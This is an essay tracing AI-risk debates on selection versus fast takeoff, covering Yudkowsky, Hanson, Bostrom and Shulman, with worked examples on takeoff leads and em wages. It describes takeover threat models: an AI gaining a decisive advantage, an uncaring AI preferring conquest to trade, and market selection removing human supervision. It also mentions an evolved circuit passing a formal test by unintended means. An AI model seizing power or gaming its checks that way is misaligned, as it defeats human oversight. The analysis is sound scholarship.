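Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy makes competent firms more common among those that exist, just as stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible in the night sky. But long-lived stars do not pass on their longevity to later stars, so nobody expects stars to develop intricate mechanisms for burning longer. He thinks the complex features of firms come mainly from human intelligence, which produces designs that take thousands of bits to specify. Bankruptcy adds only a handful, since a test that half of all firms survive adds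 one bit and a test that one in a thousand survives adds about ten.

Some commenters objected, much as Hodgson and Knudsen had argued about routines, that practices can replicate even if firms do not. One cited the economic writer Eric Beinhocker, who makes this claim about business plans. Another commenter doubted that people copy business plans accurately, since they understand the same idea differently. A third recalled how few American manufacturers had adopted the statistical quality control methods that W. Edwards Deming and others promoted from the 1930s to the 1980s. This is good evidence that useful practices can spread slowly among human managers, but much weaker evidence about firms that run on AI, because a spinoff can copy its parent's software exactly, including any software that makes decisions.

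### Why exact copies vary too little

Nanodevices, artificial machines on the scale of molecules, present the opposite problem for evolution. They might copy themselves so accurately for thousands of generations that selection would have almost no variation to act on. Yudkowsky cites a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, to encrypt each device's instructions, the same safeguard that Bostrom had considered for digital minds. A commenter asked why a checksum, a simpler method that uses a short code to reveal errors, would not be enough. The suggested answer was that an error in the checking routine might leave a mutant that still works, whereas a device with a faulty decryption routine cannot read its instructions at all.

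Some errors could bypass the instructions. For example, a robot arm missing one atom might build copies of itself with the same defect. Yudkowsky doubts that such an error would help a device spread. He imagines one that lets a device copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000, because each copy needs one fewer carbon atom. This is an advantage of one part in 100 million. The ratio of mutants to normal devices would double once every 100 million generations, or about every 3,200 years of uninterrupted copying.

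The copying could not go on nearly so long. The visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If a single device and its copies doubled in number every 1,000 seconds, they would outnumber those atoms after 266 doublings, or about three days. By then the ratio of mutants to normal devices would have risen by less than 0.0002%. But this result depends on the tiny advantage Yudkowsky chose. If a heritable error cut the copying time by a tenth, the ratio would grow almost 800-million-fold over the same 266 doublings.

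Yudkowsky adds that once replicators have used up their resources, selection can continue only if a substantial part of the population repeatedly dies and makes room. He found this frightening in the case of "grey goo", runaway nanodevices that consume the Earth. Because diamond is more stable than protein, the devices might hardly ever need replacing, and less than one generation might pass before the Sun died. The argument is strong for machines that fill a space and stay there, but weaker for AI systems that run on rented computers, because customers can replace one system with another at any time.

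### One round can be enough

In the most important reply to the post, a commenter allowed that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for complex structures, but pointed out that selection can have serious effects without creating any. Suppose nanodevices keep replicating until a separate circuit stops them, and one mutant's offspring lack a working circuit. The mutant's line keeps growing after all the others have stopped. If there are a million stopped devices and copying takes 1,000 seconds, the mutant's descendants outnumber them after 20 doublings, in less than six hours. The commenter also mentioned Hanson's space colonists, who exhaust resources in a race to expand. Selection might add little to their complexity, yet an initially very rare type could come to dominate the frontier.

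Encryption would prevent this accident, but it cannot stop a designer from leaving out the stopping circuit to make a faster product. Some commenters also doubted that designers would use encryption. One argued that decrypting instructions takes effort, that a device unable to change could not adapt to new threats, and that after 30 years of computer viruses people still had not cared enough to engineer them out at a low level. Another answered that most living replicators spend much of their energy avoiding being killed by others, and that starting again without evolution would avoid such an arms race. That would be attractive collectively, but a firm that skipped the precaution could still gain an advantage over its rivals.

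Another commenter admitted that the post made some of their own earlier statements look "a bit too absolute", but thought it might still be extremely difficult to stop the conditions from holding in the future.

### Error correction and the stability of goals

By 2021 AI safety researchers were asking more broadly whether the future will be shaped by what some capable agent wants or by selective forces that produce outcomes nobody was trying to bring about. The large effect of human planning on the planet supports the first answer, and the history of life and culture supports the second. Competition will go on determining the outcome only if no single agent races ahead of the rest and the long trend towards larger cooperating units, from cells to firms and civilisations, stops short of uniting everyone. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives agriculture as an example of a great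 change that spread through competitive pressure without anyone choosing it. He argues that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop such pressures.

Those who expect intelligence to prevail over evolution often cite error correction. One simple method is to store each bit three times and take the majority value. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. More efficient codes need far less extra storage. If a superintelligence could eliminate harmful mutations by devoting 0.001% more of its resources to storage, it would probably do so, since descendants with different goals might work against it.

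But error correction protects a program only against accidental changes. An AI may still interpret its goals differently after it learns new things or gets better at reasoning. *evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that computers can easily correct copying errors, but argues that new code comes mainly from computation itself, since a learning system changes its own code in response to its inputs. The effects of those changes in the world can then influence which variants persist. This explains how variation could continue, but not whether the variants would differ in how well they spread, or for how long.

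Defenders of error correction reply that an AI would take few risks with its goals, and would finish any dangerous self-improvement before it expanded into space. Even so, several superintelligences with different goals might arise at about the same time and expand as rivals. Perfect copying would then preserve their differences, and selection could act on those, as Bostrom had argued about the first generation of emulations.

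### Selection among designs

Yudkowsky's argument against blind cumulative adaptation is convincing for machines that copy themselves exactly and that intelligent agents can redesign. Waiting hundreds of generations for a small random improvement makes little sense if an engineer can make a large one in an afternoon. *The Selfish Machine*, a later paper on Hendrycks's predictions, argues more generally that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it.

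Yudkowsky's argument still allows for sorting among designs, as his own comparison of bits shows. If people supply thousands of bits of design and the market adds only three, those three bits are enough to pick one design out of eight. The market may pick the one whose maker cut costs by removing human supervision.

Ruling out this outcome requires a reason to think that no such competition will happen, or that somebody will control it. Yudkowsky had given Hanson such a reason in 1998, when he predicted that a self-improving program would advance in sudden jumps.

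## How did the fast-takeoff picture push selection arguments aside?

Yudkowsky's prediction of sudden jumps grew into an account of how AI would transform the world. In outline, it has five steps:

1. An AI that can improve its own design uses each improvement to make the next, so its gains compound.
2. The gains come so quickly that the first project to reach this stage gets a decisive strategic advantage.
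3. That project, or the AI itself, becomes a singleton.
4. The goals of this one system then settle the future.
5. The most valuable work is therefore to make sure that the first such system has good goals.

Selection stops operating at step 3, when only one competitor is left. These steps imply that competition among many AIs would end too soon to matter, not that it would be harmless. The conclusion therefore depends on two claims, that improvement will be very fast and that one project can keep its gains to itself.

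### Compounding improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues restated the idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and described preventing such a catastrophe as the aim of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

Yudkowsky explained the mechanism in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), and more fully in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Both use the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in December 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom leads, on average, to k further neutrons. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile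 had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count grew so slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For a self-improving AI, the counterpart of k is the further improvement that each unit of improvement yields. Suppose the gain is only the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that does 1,000 units of work on itself gains 6.908 units. If it then puts in 1,006.908 units, it gains 6.915, so reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky calls this an intelligence fizzle. If k is slightly above 1, the whole economy grows exponentially and AIs do a growing share of the work, a view he attributes to Hanson. Only a k well above 1 gives an explosion.

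Yudkowsky bases his case for high returns partly on human evolution. Our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain in intelligence was apparently not much harder than the last. All later progress of civilisation came from brains whose basic design people could not change, but an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing.

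This is suggestive, but it leaves the size of k unknown, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. In the 2008 chapter he gave three reasons for assuming that very large jumps are possible. He thought such jumps were likely, he thought this was the cautious assumption, and he hoped it would discourage people from building AI they did not understand. Only the first is a reason to expect a fast takeoff rather than to prepare for one.

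### How big a lead would a project need?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about all this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted the posts, with later material, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the sudden rise of a self-improving AI.)

Hanson began by imagining a company that privately uses its tools to improve those tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the team led by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, which showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had foreseen that computers would be unusually good at helping people improve computers, and his team worked for years to use them that way. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing anybody. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small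 insights, which come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, because they did too little to improve the minds that designed them.

Whether a project can form a singleton depends on how fast it grows compared with the gap between it and its rivals. If two projects grow at the same rate, one starts earlier, and neither learns from the other, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into its head start.

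| Doubling time | Advantage from a 7-day lead | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (roughly the pace of the world economy) | 0.09% | 4.7% |
| 1 month | 17% | about 4,100 times |
| 1 hour | as large as physical limits allow | as large as physical limits allow |

Hanson found growth like that in the bottom row the hardest part of Yudkowsky's position to believe. An AI that doubled its abilities every hour would outpace its rivals and anyone's ability to react, and no earlier trend suggested such a rate. He estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude in about a week to go from insignificance to taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant this. He imagined that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and that the AI would then gain two to six orders of magnitude before it developed molecular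 nanotechnology, and more after that.

Yudkowsky also said that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. A two-year takeoff is a much weaker claim than a one-week takeoff, but it makes the argument depend on secrecy instead of speed.

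### Would the gains stay in one place?

The table's middle row shows why secrecy matters. Hanson himself expected machine minds to bring economic doubling times of a month to a year. With a doubling time of one month, a one-year lead would be overwhelming if nothing leaked, but he expected a great deal to leak.

Hanson noted that farming and industry each raised the growth rate of the human economy enormously, but their pioneers did not eliminate everyone else, whereas one early form of life seems to have eliminated all its competitors. He attributed the difference mainly to how easily information spreads between people who share standards. He would expect a takeoff in one place only if the barriers to sharing information were more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees than those between farming or industrial societies.

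Yudkowsky thought that an AI's improvements to itself would mostly not spread to other AIs. Even two copies of the same program that formed separate concepts of an apple would have no common language for exchanging what they had learned, and programs of different designs would find it harder still. AI developers in 2008 shared data and some general algorithms, but hardly any of what their systems had learned from the data, because it was easier to download the data and repeat the learning.

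In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky compared the two kinds of barrier. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge others had produced. Chimpanzees could not import the genes that made human brains better, so they fell further behind. He then described two extremes. In the local extreme, a few secretive projects have incompatible designs, and a seven-day lead becomes a very large one. In the global extreme, many similar AIs trade improvements, no single AI can pull far ahead, and nobody is in overall control.

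He still expected something close to the local extreme, mainly because high enough returns would produce a singleton almost regardless of the other conditions. For example, if a discovery gave its owner superintelligence within five seconds, a rival would be unlikely to make the same discovery in that time. He called this example too extreme to be plausible. But he now took the alternative more seriously. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would become more alike as the field matured.

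Yudkowsky's point about sharing depended partly on how people built AI in 2008. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives developers who are behind a trained model to start from, even if nobody can transfer individual pieces of its knowledge into a different design. But a company that keeps its weights secret can still hold on to much of its lead.

In the global extreme, AIs would trade improvements with one another in a shared economy. Biological brains cannot install new algorithms, so people would be like a poor country in which nobody can invest. Yudkowsky wrote of this outcome, "The humans are not out of the woods." He predicted that even without a singleton, humans would lose ground through competition unless some AIs valued them for their own sake.

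### Total Tech Wars and Singletons Rule OK

Hanson also thought it dangerous to talk about AI as a race with one winner. In his post "Total Tech Wars" of 29 November 2008, he wrote that people can frame any new technology as a war, since some will gain more than others. He argued that if a large enough group believes its opponents will settle for nothing less than total victory, it will refuse to cooperate and its opponents will have to do the same, which makes the belief true. He wanted firms to develop emulations for ordinary profit and to become dependent on one another, and he asked for a better reason to treat AI as an exception.

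Yudkowsky replied that whether a leader can dominate depends on the technology. In the first kind of case, progress is smooth and nobody can dominate, whatever people believe. In the second, the leader will dominate if everyone keeps secrets but not if they share, so beliefs can be self-fulfilling. In the third, progress comes in such steep jumps that whoever makes the next discovery can take over even after everyone has shared everything. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second group and AI to the third. He argued that an AI in this position with no concern for people would have no motive to trade, giving trade a value of 10 and taking over the universe a value of 1,000.

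The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", he explained that such an AI could be a benevolent singleton. He found a future without a singleton abhorrent because agents would spend vast resources defending themselves, and most would degenerate into replicators that only raced to seize new territory. He took this picture from Hanson's own writing on space colonisation. Carl Shulman, a researcher who contributed to the debate, suggested that idealists with a lead in emulations might try to form a singleton because the likely alternative was a race of this kind.

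Yudkowsky therefore accepted a selection argument and used it, much as Bostrom had in 2004, as a reason to want a singleton. This is consistent with his 2007 conditions for selection, because such a race needs only sorting. He said that if he turned out to be wrong about self-improvement, he would try to have emulations set up a constitutional order that could stop their descendants from running the race. The order would be enforced by the software they ran on and controlled by majority vote.

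Hanson agreed that a singleton might be desirable if people could choose the right sort, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one.

### What would evolved creatures want?

In a 5 December post called "Evolved Desires", Hanson tried to make selection itself the subject. He argued that the future will be roughly either a singleton or a competition, and that people need to know what competition would produce before they can choose between the two. Reasoning about selection can help them predict what successful creatures will want, which is otherwise very hard to forecast.

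He predicted that selection would shape attitudes to risk, leaving mostly lineages that behave as if they valued the logarithm of their numbers. Suppose that in each period a lineage can accept a gamble that multiplies its numbers by 3 or by 0.2 with equal probability. The gamble multiplies numbers by 1.6 on average, but one good result and one bad result together leave a lineage with 0.6 of what it had. Over many periods, nearly every lineage that accepts the gamble will have about as many bad results as good ones, so almost all of them will dwindle. Lineages that behave as if they valued the logarithm refuse the gamble, because the average logarithm of 3 and 0.2 is negative.

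If each member of the lineage gambles separately, the good and bad results even out, and the lineage does grow by about 1.6 a period. Hanson therefore expected evolved creatures to accept many private risks but to be very afraid of risks that threaten their whole lineage, such as an all-out war.

Shulman had claimed the opposite. He argued that a war for the solar system might be the last contest that mattered, and that there is a limit to how much anyone can win. If a lineage valued resources in proportion to its share of the total, a 1% chance of winning everything would be worth as much to it as an equal share in a peaceful division among 100 lineages. Hanson replied that selection could not have prepared creatures for a final battle, because their ancestors would never have fought one.

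Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics for repeated gambles but not the conclusion about desires. A creature that valued its total numbers and one that valued the logarithm of those numbers would behave alike over a long series of gambles, so selection could not favour either one. The two might still behave differently in a single decisive war. If Shulman was right about such creatures, competition among evolved AIs might be unstable and end in a singleton. The exchange ended without agreement.

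### Superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the fast-takeoff account to a much wider public. He wrote the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential, and if it rises quickly enough, the takeoff slows down.

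Bostrom judged whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. In past races for important technologies, such as nuclear weapons and rockets, the second power had typically been a few months to a few years behind. A takeoff lasting days would probably fit within that gap. One lasting decades would leave time for many projects to catch up, and one lasting months or a few years might or might not leave enough time.

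Bostrom then asked whether the holder of such an advantage would use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. He thought that an AI would have fewer reasons for restraint than a human government, which may dislike large gambles and has to keep its own members in agreement.

*Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, records the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. If Davis is right, a project could be far ahead in AI and still be unable to disarm its rivals, and competition would continue.

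*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book's central argument, shows how completely the subject had come to center on a single agent. Its first premise is that one superintelligence could take control of any resource on Earth, including humans. Two further premises are that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that agents with different final goals will seek many of the same means. None of these premises involves a population of competing AIs.

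### What the multipolar chapter kept

The eleventh of the fifteen chapters in *Superintelligence* covers competition and takes up about a tenth of the text. In it, Bostrom says a multipolar world might come about by itself or because people wanted to avoid concentrating power.

The chapter keeps most of the 2004 essay. The All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario returns under the heading "Would maximally efficient work be fun?", the Mindless Outsourcers under "Unconscious outsourcers?", and the case against trusting evolution under "Evolution is not necessarily up". Bostrom describes a rich society without consciousness as "a Disneyland without children".

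The new material is mostly economics. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s as machines came to do their work more cheaply. People who owned capital could live well on it for a time, but a growing population would erode their incomes. *Superintelligence 18*, another part of the reading guide, summarises his view that biological humans might lead poor, meagre lives while far more numerous AIs worked almost as slaves, perhaps because their makers had selected minds that liked it.

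Bostrom also came to treat the singleton differently. In 2004 he presented it as the remedy for evolution, but in 2014 he mostly treated it as the likely result of a fast takeoff, and the urgent problem was to control the AI that forms it. He ended even the multipolar chapter by asking whether a multipolar world would last. A second, faster transition might follow the arrival of emulations, groups of identical copies might cooperate well enough to outgrow everyone else, or the competing powers might unite by treaty.

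### Was it an eclipse?

"Eclipse" is a fairly good word for what happened to the attention selection arguments received. "Evolved Desires" fills 11 pages of a book of more than 700. The discussion of local and global takeoffs in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* takes up about 6 of nearly 90 pages, and little of it is about what competition would select for. These counts leave out some related material, such as several of Hanson's posts on competing emulations, but most of the effort went to other topics.

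Work on selection continued. Hanson went on to work out a competitive economy of emulations in detail. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that selection would favour groups of copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another. He thought such groups might override human values but might also solve some cooperation problems.

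None of these works refutes the selection argument. Yudkowsky's 2007 post came nearest, but it did not rule out sorting, and in 2008 he clearly expected unrestrained competition to end badly. He and Bostrom set the problem aside because they thought a singleton would probably arrive first. If they were right about speed, this priority was reasonable, since a badly designed singleton would leave nobody to correct the mistake. If they were wrong, the selection problem remained. Direct evidence on whether they were right about speed came only with the AI systems of the 2020s.

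Even a fast takeoff would allow one round of selection, among the projects trying to start it. Yudkowsky conceded that a careful project might have to forbid its AI to change itself without proof that the changes were safe, which would be a significant handicap against less restrained competitors. Suppose there are ten projects and only the slowest takes this precaution. A takeoff that lasts days will then put a careless project in control of the world, although nobody preferred carelessness for its own sake. Yudkowsky proposed giving careful projects better researchers or more computing power, and he thought this might be enough if the competition was close.

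He worried less about a world of many AIs than the selection argument warrants. He reasoned that if one in a million cooperating AIs cared about people, a millionth of the universe would go to things people value, which is still an enormous amount. But that share would shrink if concern for people slowed the caring AI's growth even slightly, unless the AIs had agreed to protect that share.

Evolution remained prominent throughout, but in other roles. Yudkowsky used its slowness to show how much faster engineers might go, and its success in producing human beings as proof that blind search can create intelligence. Bostrom used it to warn about training. He described an experiment in which an evolutionary search for an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead produced a kind of radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit met the formal test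 but was not what the experimenters wanted. Unlike selection arguments, this kind of warning fitted the fast-takeoff picture because it does not depend on competition between AIs.

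## What did Hanson predict for a competitive economy of emulated minds?

Hanson was already describing a world of many competing machine minds well before the 2008 debate. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that writing an intelligent program from scratch would be extremely hard, but that engineers would learn to model small pieces of the brain, such as single cells. They could then reproduce a whole brain in a computer without understanding how it worked, just as a programmer can move software to a new kind of machine. These emulations would have human abilities and motives, so employers would want them as workers.

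### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. That depends largely on whether its wages would cover a minimum standard of living. If wages are well above the minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She therefore keeps agreeing to copies until the wage falls to her minimum.

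Most emulated lawyers might refuse to do this, but a few willing ones are enough, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. The wage for contract law then drops to roughly the lowest that any capable one of them will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one person.

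Hanson thought wages would stop falling somewhere above subsistence if values stayed as they are, because few people who would make productive emulations would work for a bare living. But as wages fell, only those willing to live on less would keep making copies, so the population would soon have the values of the few original emulations who accepted the lowest pay. This is sorting, since it requires no new values. Investors would speed it up by lending to such people, who would be the most likely to repay. After that, values could change only as fast as minds drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

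Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that put their money into whatever earned the best long-term return, including training and useful leisure. A lineage that copied itself just because it liked having copies around would be numerous for a while, then lose ground. Selection would remove only the "frills" that did not pay for themselves. He also expected it to favour a relaxed attitude to death. A copy that takes on a risky venture may run out of money and lose its hardware. Some people would refuse such a risk, while others would think it little worse than getting drunk and forgetting a party, because they would lose only the experiences since the last copy was made.

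### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and are not Hanson's. Suppose emulations at first earn 100 times subsistence, which here means the cost of running one copy. The number of copies doubles every month, total output doubles every year, and the wage is output per copy. After t months the wage, in multiples of subsistence, is

100 × 2^(t/12) / 2^t = 100 × 2^(−11t/12)

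This reaches 1 when t = (12/11) × log₂(100), which is about 7.25 months.

| Month | Copies (start = 1) | Output (start = 1) | Wage (subsistence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.06 | 53 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.19 | 15 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.41 | 2.2 |
| 7.25 | 152 | 1.52 | 1 |

Output has grown by half, but 152 copies now share it, so each earns a hundredth of what the first one did. A starting wage of 1,000 times subsistence would delay this by only 3.6 months. Once the wage reaches subsistence, the number of copies can grow no faster than output, because extra copies could not pay for their hardware.

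The result depends on how much faster the number of copies grows than output. If output doubled every month and copies every week, wages would reach subsistence in about two months. If output kept pace with the copies, wages would not fall. Hanson expected copies to multiply faster than output because emulations need no childhood or schooling, so their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build hardware and people can arrange loans. He noted that the example leaves out the time an economy takes to absorb new workers, since jobs differ and most learning comes from working alongside others. The example also gives all output to the copies, although lenders and landlords would take some of it.

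Hanson predicted that total wealth would rise despite low wages. He argued that ordinary people who owned shares in the firms lending to emulations could stop working and still get richer. In 1994 he advised readers to depend less on wages and save more.

### Why a few originals would supply most workers

In an ordinary labour market the best lawyer can fill only one job, so the next job goes to somebody less able. An employer who can copy the best lawyer has no reason to hire anyone else for similar work. An emulated lawyer who does 10% less work on the same hardware earns less while wages are far above running costs, but cannot earn enough to keep running once wages have fallen to the best lawyer's running cost.

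Hanson suggested in 1994 that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs. This would happen if scanning a new person cost much more than copying an existing emulation, or if the first emulations ran so fast that they gained far more experience than later ones. He allowed for exceptions in trades that need creativity, where copies of one mind might do badly because they think alike. He also argued that delaying the technology would make the outcome less equal, because hardware would keep getting cheaper and the first emulations would start with a bigger advantage.

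Hanson predicted that skilled workers would no longer earn much more than unskilled ones. In a passage of his later book that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted on the website Econlib, he points out that even the most skilled emulation can be as plentiful as any other. Firms today hire fewer lawyers and more janitors partly because lawyers cost more, so with a smaller wage gap, emulations would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

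### Burning the cosmic commons

Emulated minds would compete over wages in an economy with laws and loans. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considered how selection would work without enforceable property rights. He imagined colonists who travel between stars in small "seeds", build a colony at each star they reach, and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first gets the star. He assumed that colonists' values vary, that each colony decides for itself, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

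The number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources a colony has for launching seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. If G were 2, a lineage could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, accept fewer survivors, and still keep up its numbers while overtaking everyone else. Others would then have to do the same or fall behind. The frontier therefore speeds up until G is 1, and only one of all the seeds launched from each star founds a new colony.

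Suppose a frontier colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in 1,000 survives. A rival lineage flies just as fast but uses 20% of its resources for comfortable lives. It launches 800 seeds per colony, so each colony founds 0.8 new ones on average. After 10 generations it has 11% of its original number of colonies, and after 20 it has about 1%. It could maintain its numbers by travelling more slowly, but others would already have taken the stars it reached.

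In Hanson's equations, a colony reinvests everything in growth until a certain moment, then puts almost everything into seeds. Colonists would value a million seeds able to penetrate twice as far through space as highly as a trillion ordinary ones. Those who fell behind the frontier would keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

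Hanson had in mind the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. A wave of colonists might have passed our region long ago and left most of its matter unused, because slow projects such as enclosing a star would have brought returns too slowly. If the model is right, astronomers should be able to see a wall of colonising activity at some distance. On the email list where Bostrom would soon tie the singleton to this paper, Hal Finney suggested that people might still draw some simple conclusions about minds far beyond their own, and that Hanson's reasoning from selection was perhaps an example. In a post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Finney compared people to butterflies, which understand nothing about human life but still do well to avoid large animals.

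The argument is persuasive if its assumptions hold, but two of them are open to doubt. One is that there will be many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range colonisation, which uses limited resources and takes few generations. Competition might then produce different strategies. In the illustration above, a lineage that gives up 20% of its resources still has 51% of the colonies it would otherwise have had after three generations.

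The other doubtful assumption is that providing good lives greatly slows expansion. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" turn star systems into homes for large numbers of happy people, while the "Locusts" care only about expanding. The Eudaimonians could launch their seeds first and leave a small group behind to build the homes. If this took 1% of each colony's resources, they would still have 37% of their colonies after 100 generations.

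Hanson said the model neglected property rights and coordination among colonies. Hanson (2008) made coordination central. He wrote that whether settlers are rapacious or careful depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Without large-scale coordination, selection determines the mix of the two.

### The numbers in *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the 1994 article into a detailed picture of a society of emulations, or "ems". He assumed that brains would remain too complicated for anyone to redesign usefully, apart from a limited set of adjustments, and that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. His main figures are these:

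- The economy might double every few weeks instead of every 15 years or so. Hanson bases his estimate on how long factories need to produce their own mass of machinery, and on the historical pattern in which each economic era has grown faster than the one before.
- Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. A clan is all the copies of one original human.
- Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it.
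- Almost all wages fall to within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 competing humans have become ems and 1,000 useful adjustments are available.

The era might last only a year or two. Doubling every month, the economy would grow between 4,000-fold and 17-million-fold in that time. But a typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so to that em the era would seem to last a thousand years or more.

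Hanson predicted that most em work would be done by "spurs", copies that begin a task at the start of a working day and end or retire when it is done. Using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, because they need no nights off. He expected ems to be poor but not miserable, living in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger or sickness. Biological humans would be unable to earn wages, and their share of the world's wealth would fall while total wealth grew fast.

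Hanson expected all this to happen unless people made a special effort to avoid it. He wrote that strong global regulation of copying could prevent it, but would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage. Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 and used it to argue for a singleton, whereas Hanson went on to ask what life would be like without one.

### Copies willing to be deleted

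Carl Shulman thought competition among emulations might itself lead to a singleton. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could save a worker's state when the worker was most alert, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best results as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Adaptations would then accumulate over generations, whereas the selection in Hanson's 1994 argument sorted existing people. Once wages were close to subsistence, a lineage with even a modest advantage could bid up the price of hardware until other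 emulations could no longer afford to run.

Shulman thought the necessary attitudes already existed. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept death. An emulation that cared equally about its two future copies would also want them to care about each other, and could train them to do so.

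Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. If each of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation, individuals who value their own lives would find that loss appalling, while a superorganism would recover from it as soon as it had built new hardware.

These abilities would make a singleton easier to create. A government could staff its police with copies of one trusted mind and replace each copy before its loyalties drifted. Rival powers could enforce treaties with joint inspection teams that regularly reverted to a saved state, so that inspectors could not pass on secrets. Shulman thought this raised the risk of a singleton with bad values and lowered the risk of endless competition. He recommended carefully shaping the character of the first emulations, because their descendants might form the singleton.

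Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that evolution and human organisations achieve shared values in small units such as a brain or a team, but much less in nations. Keeping values identical takes more effort when copies adapt to different jobs. A group that always returned to one saved mind would innovate less, because what many copies have learned is hard to merge. Property rights and contracts could provide most of the gains. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay, much as farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough.

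This is a good reply on the size of groups, and Shulman's paper barely addresses the costs Hanson raises. But the two agree on the trait that matters most to their argument, a willingness to exist only briefly. Hanson forecasts that spurs, which are short-lived copies, will do most of the work. Whether minds accept a short existence out of loyalty or by contract, lineages that refuse would fall behind.

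### Objections to the book

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubted that anyone can forecast a society in such detail. Hanson had cited the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 predicted life a century later, as an example of success, but Alexander judged at most eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. He was especially wary of the assumption that competition leads people to the best institutions, since the same reasoning led Watkins to expect that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Hanson claimed only that his analysis would be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold.

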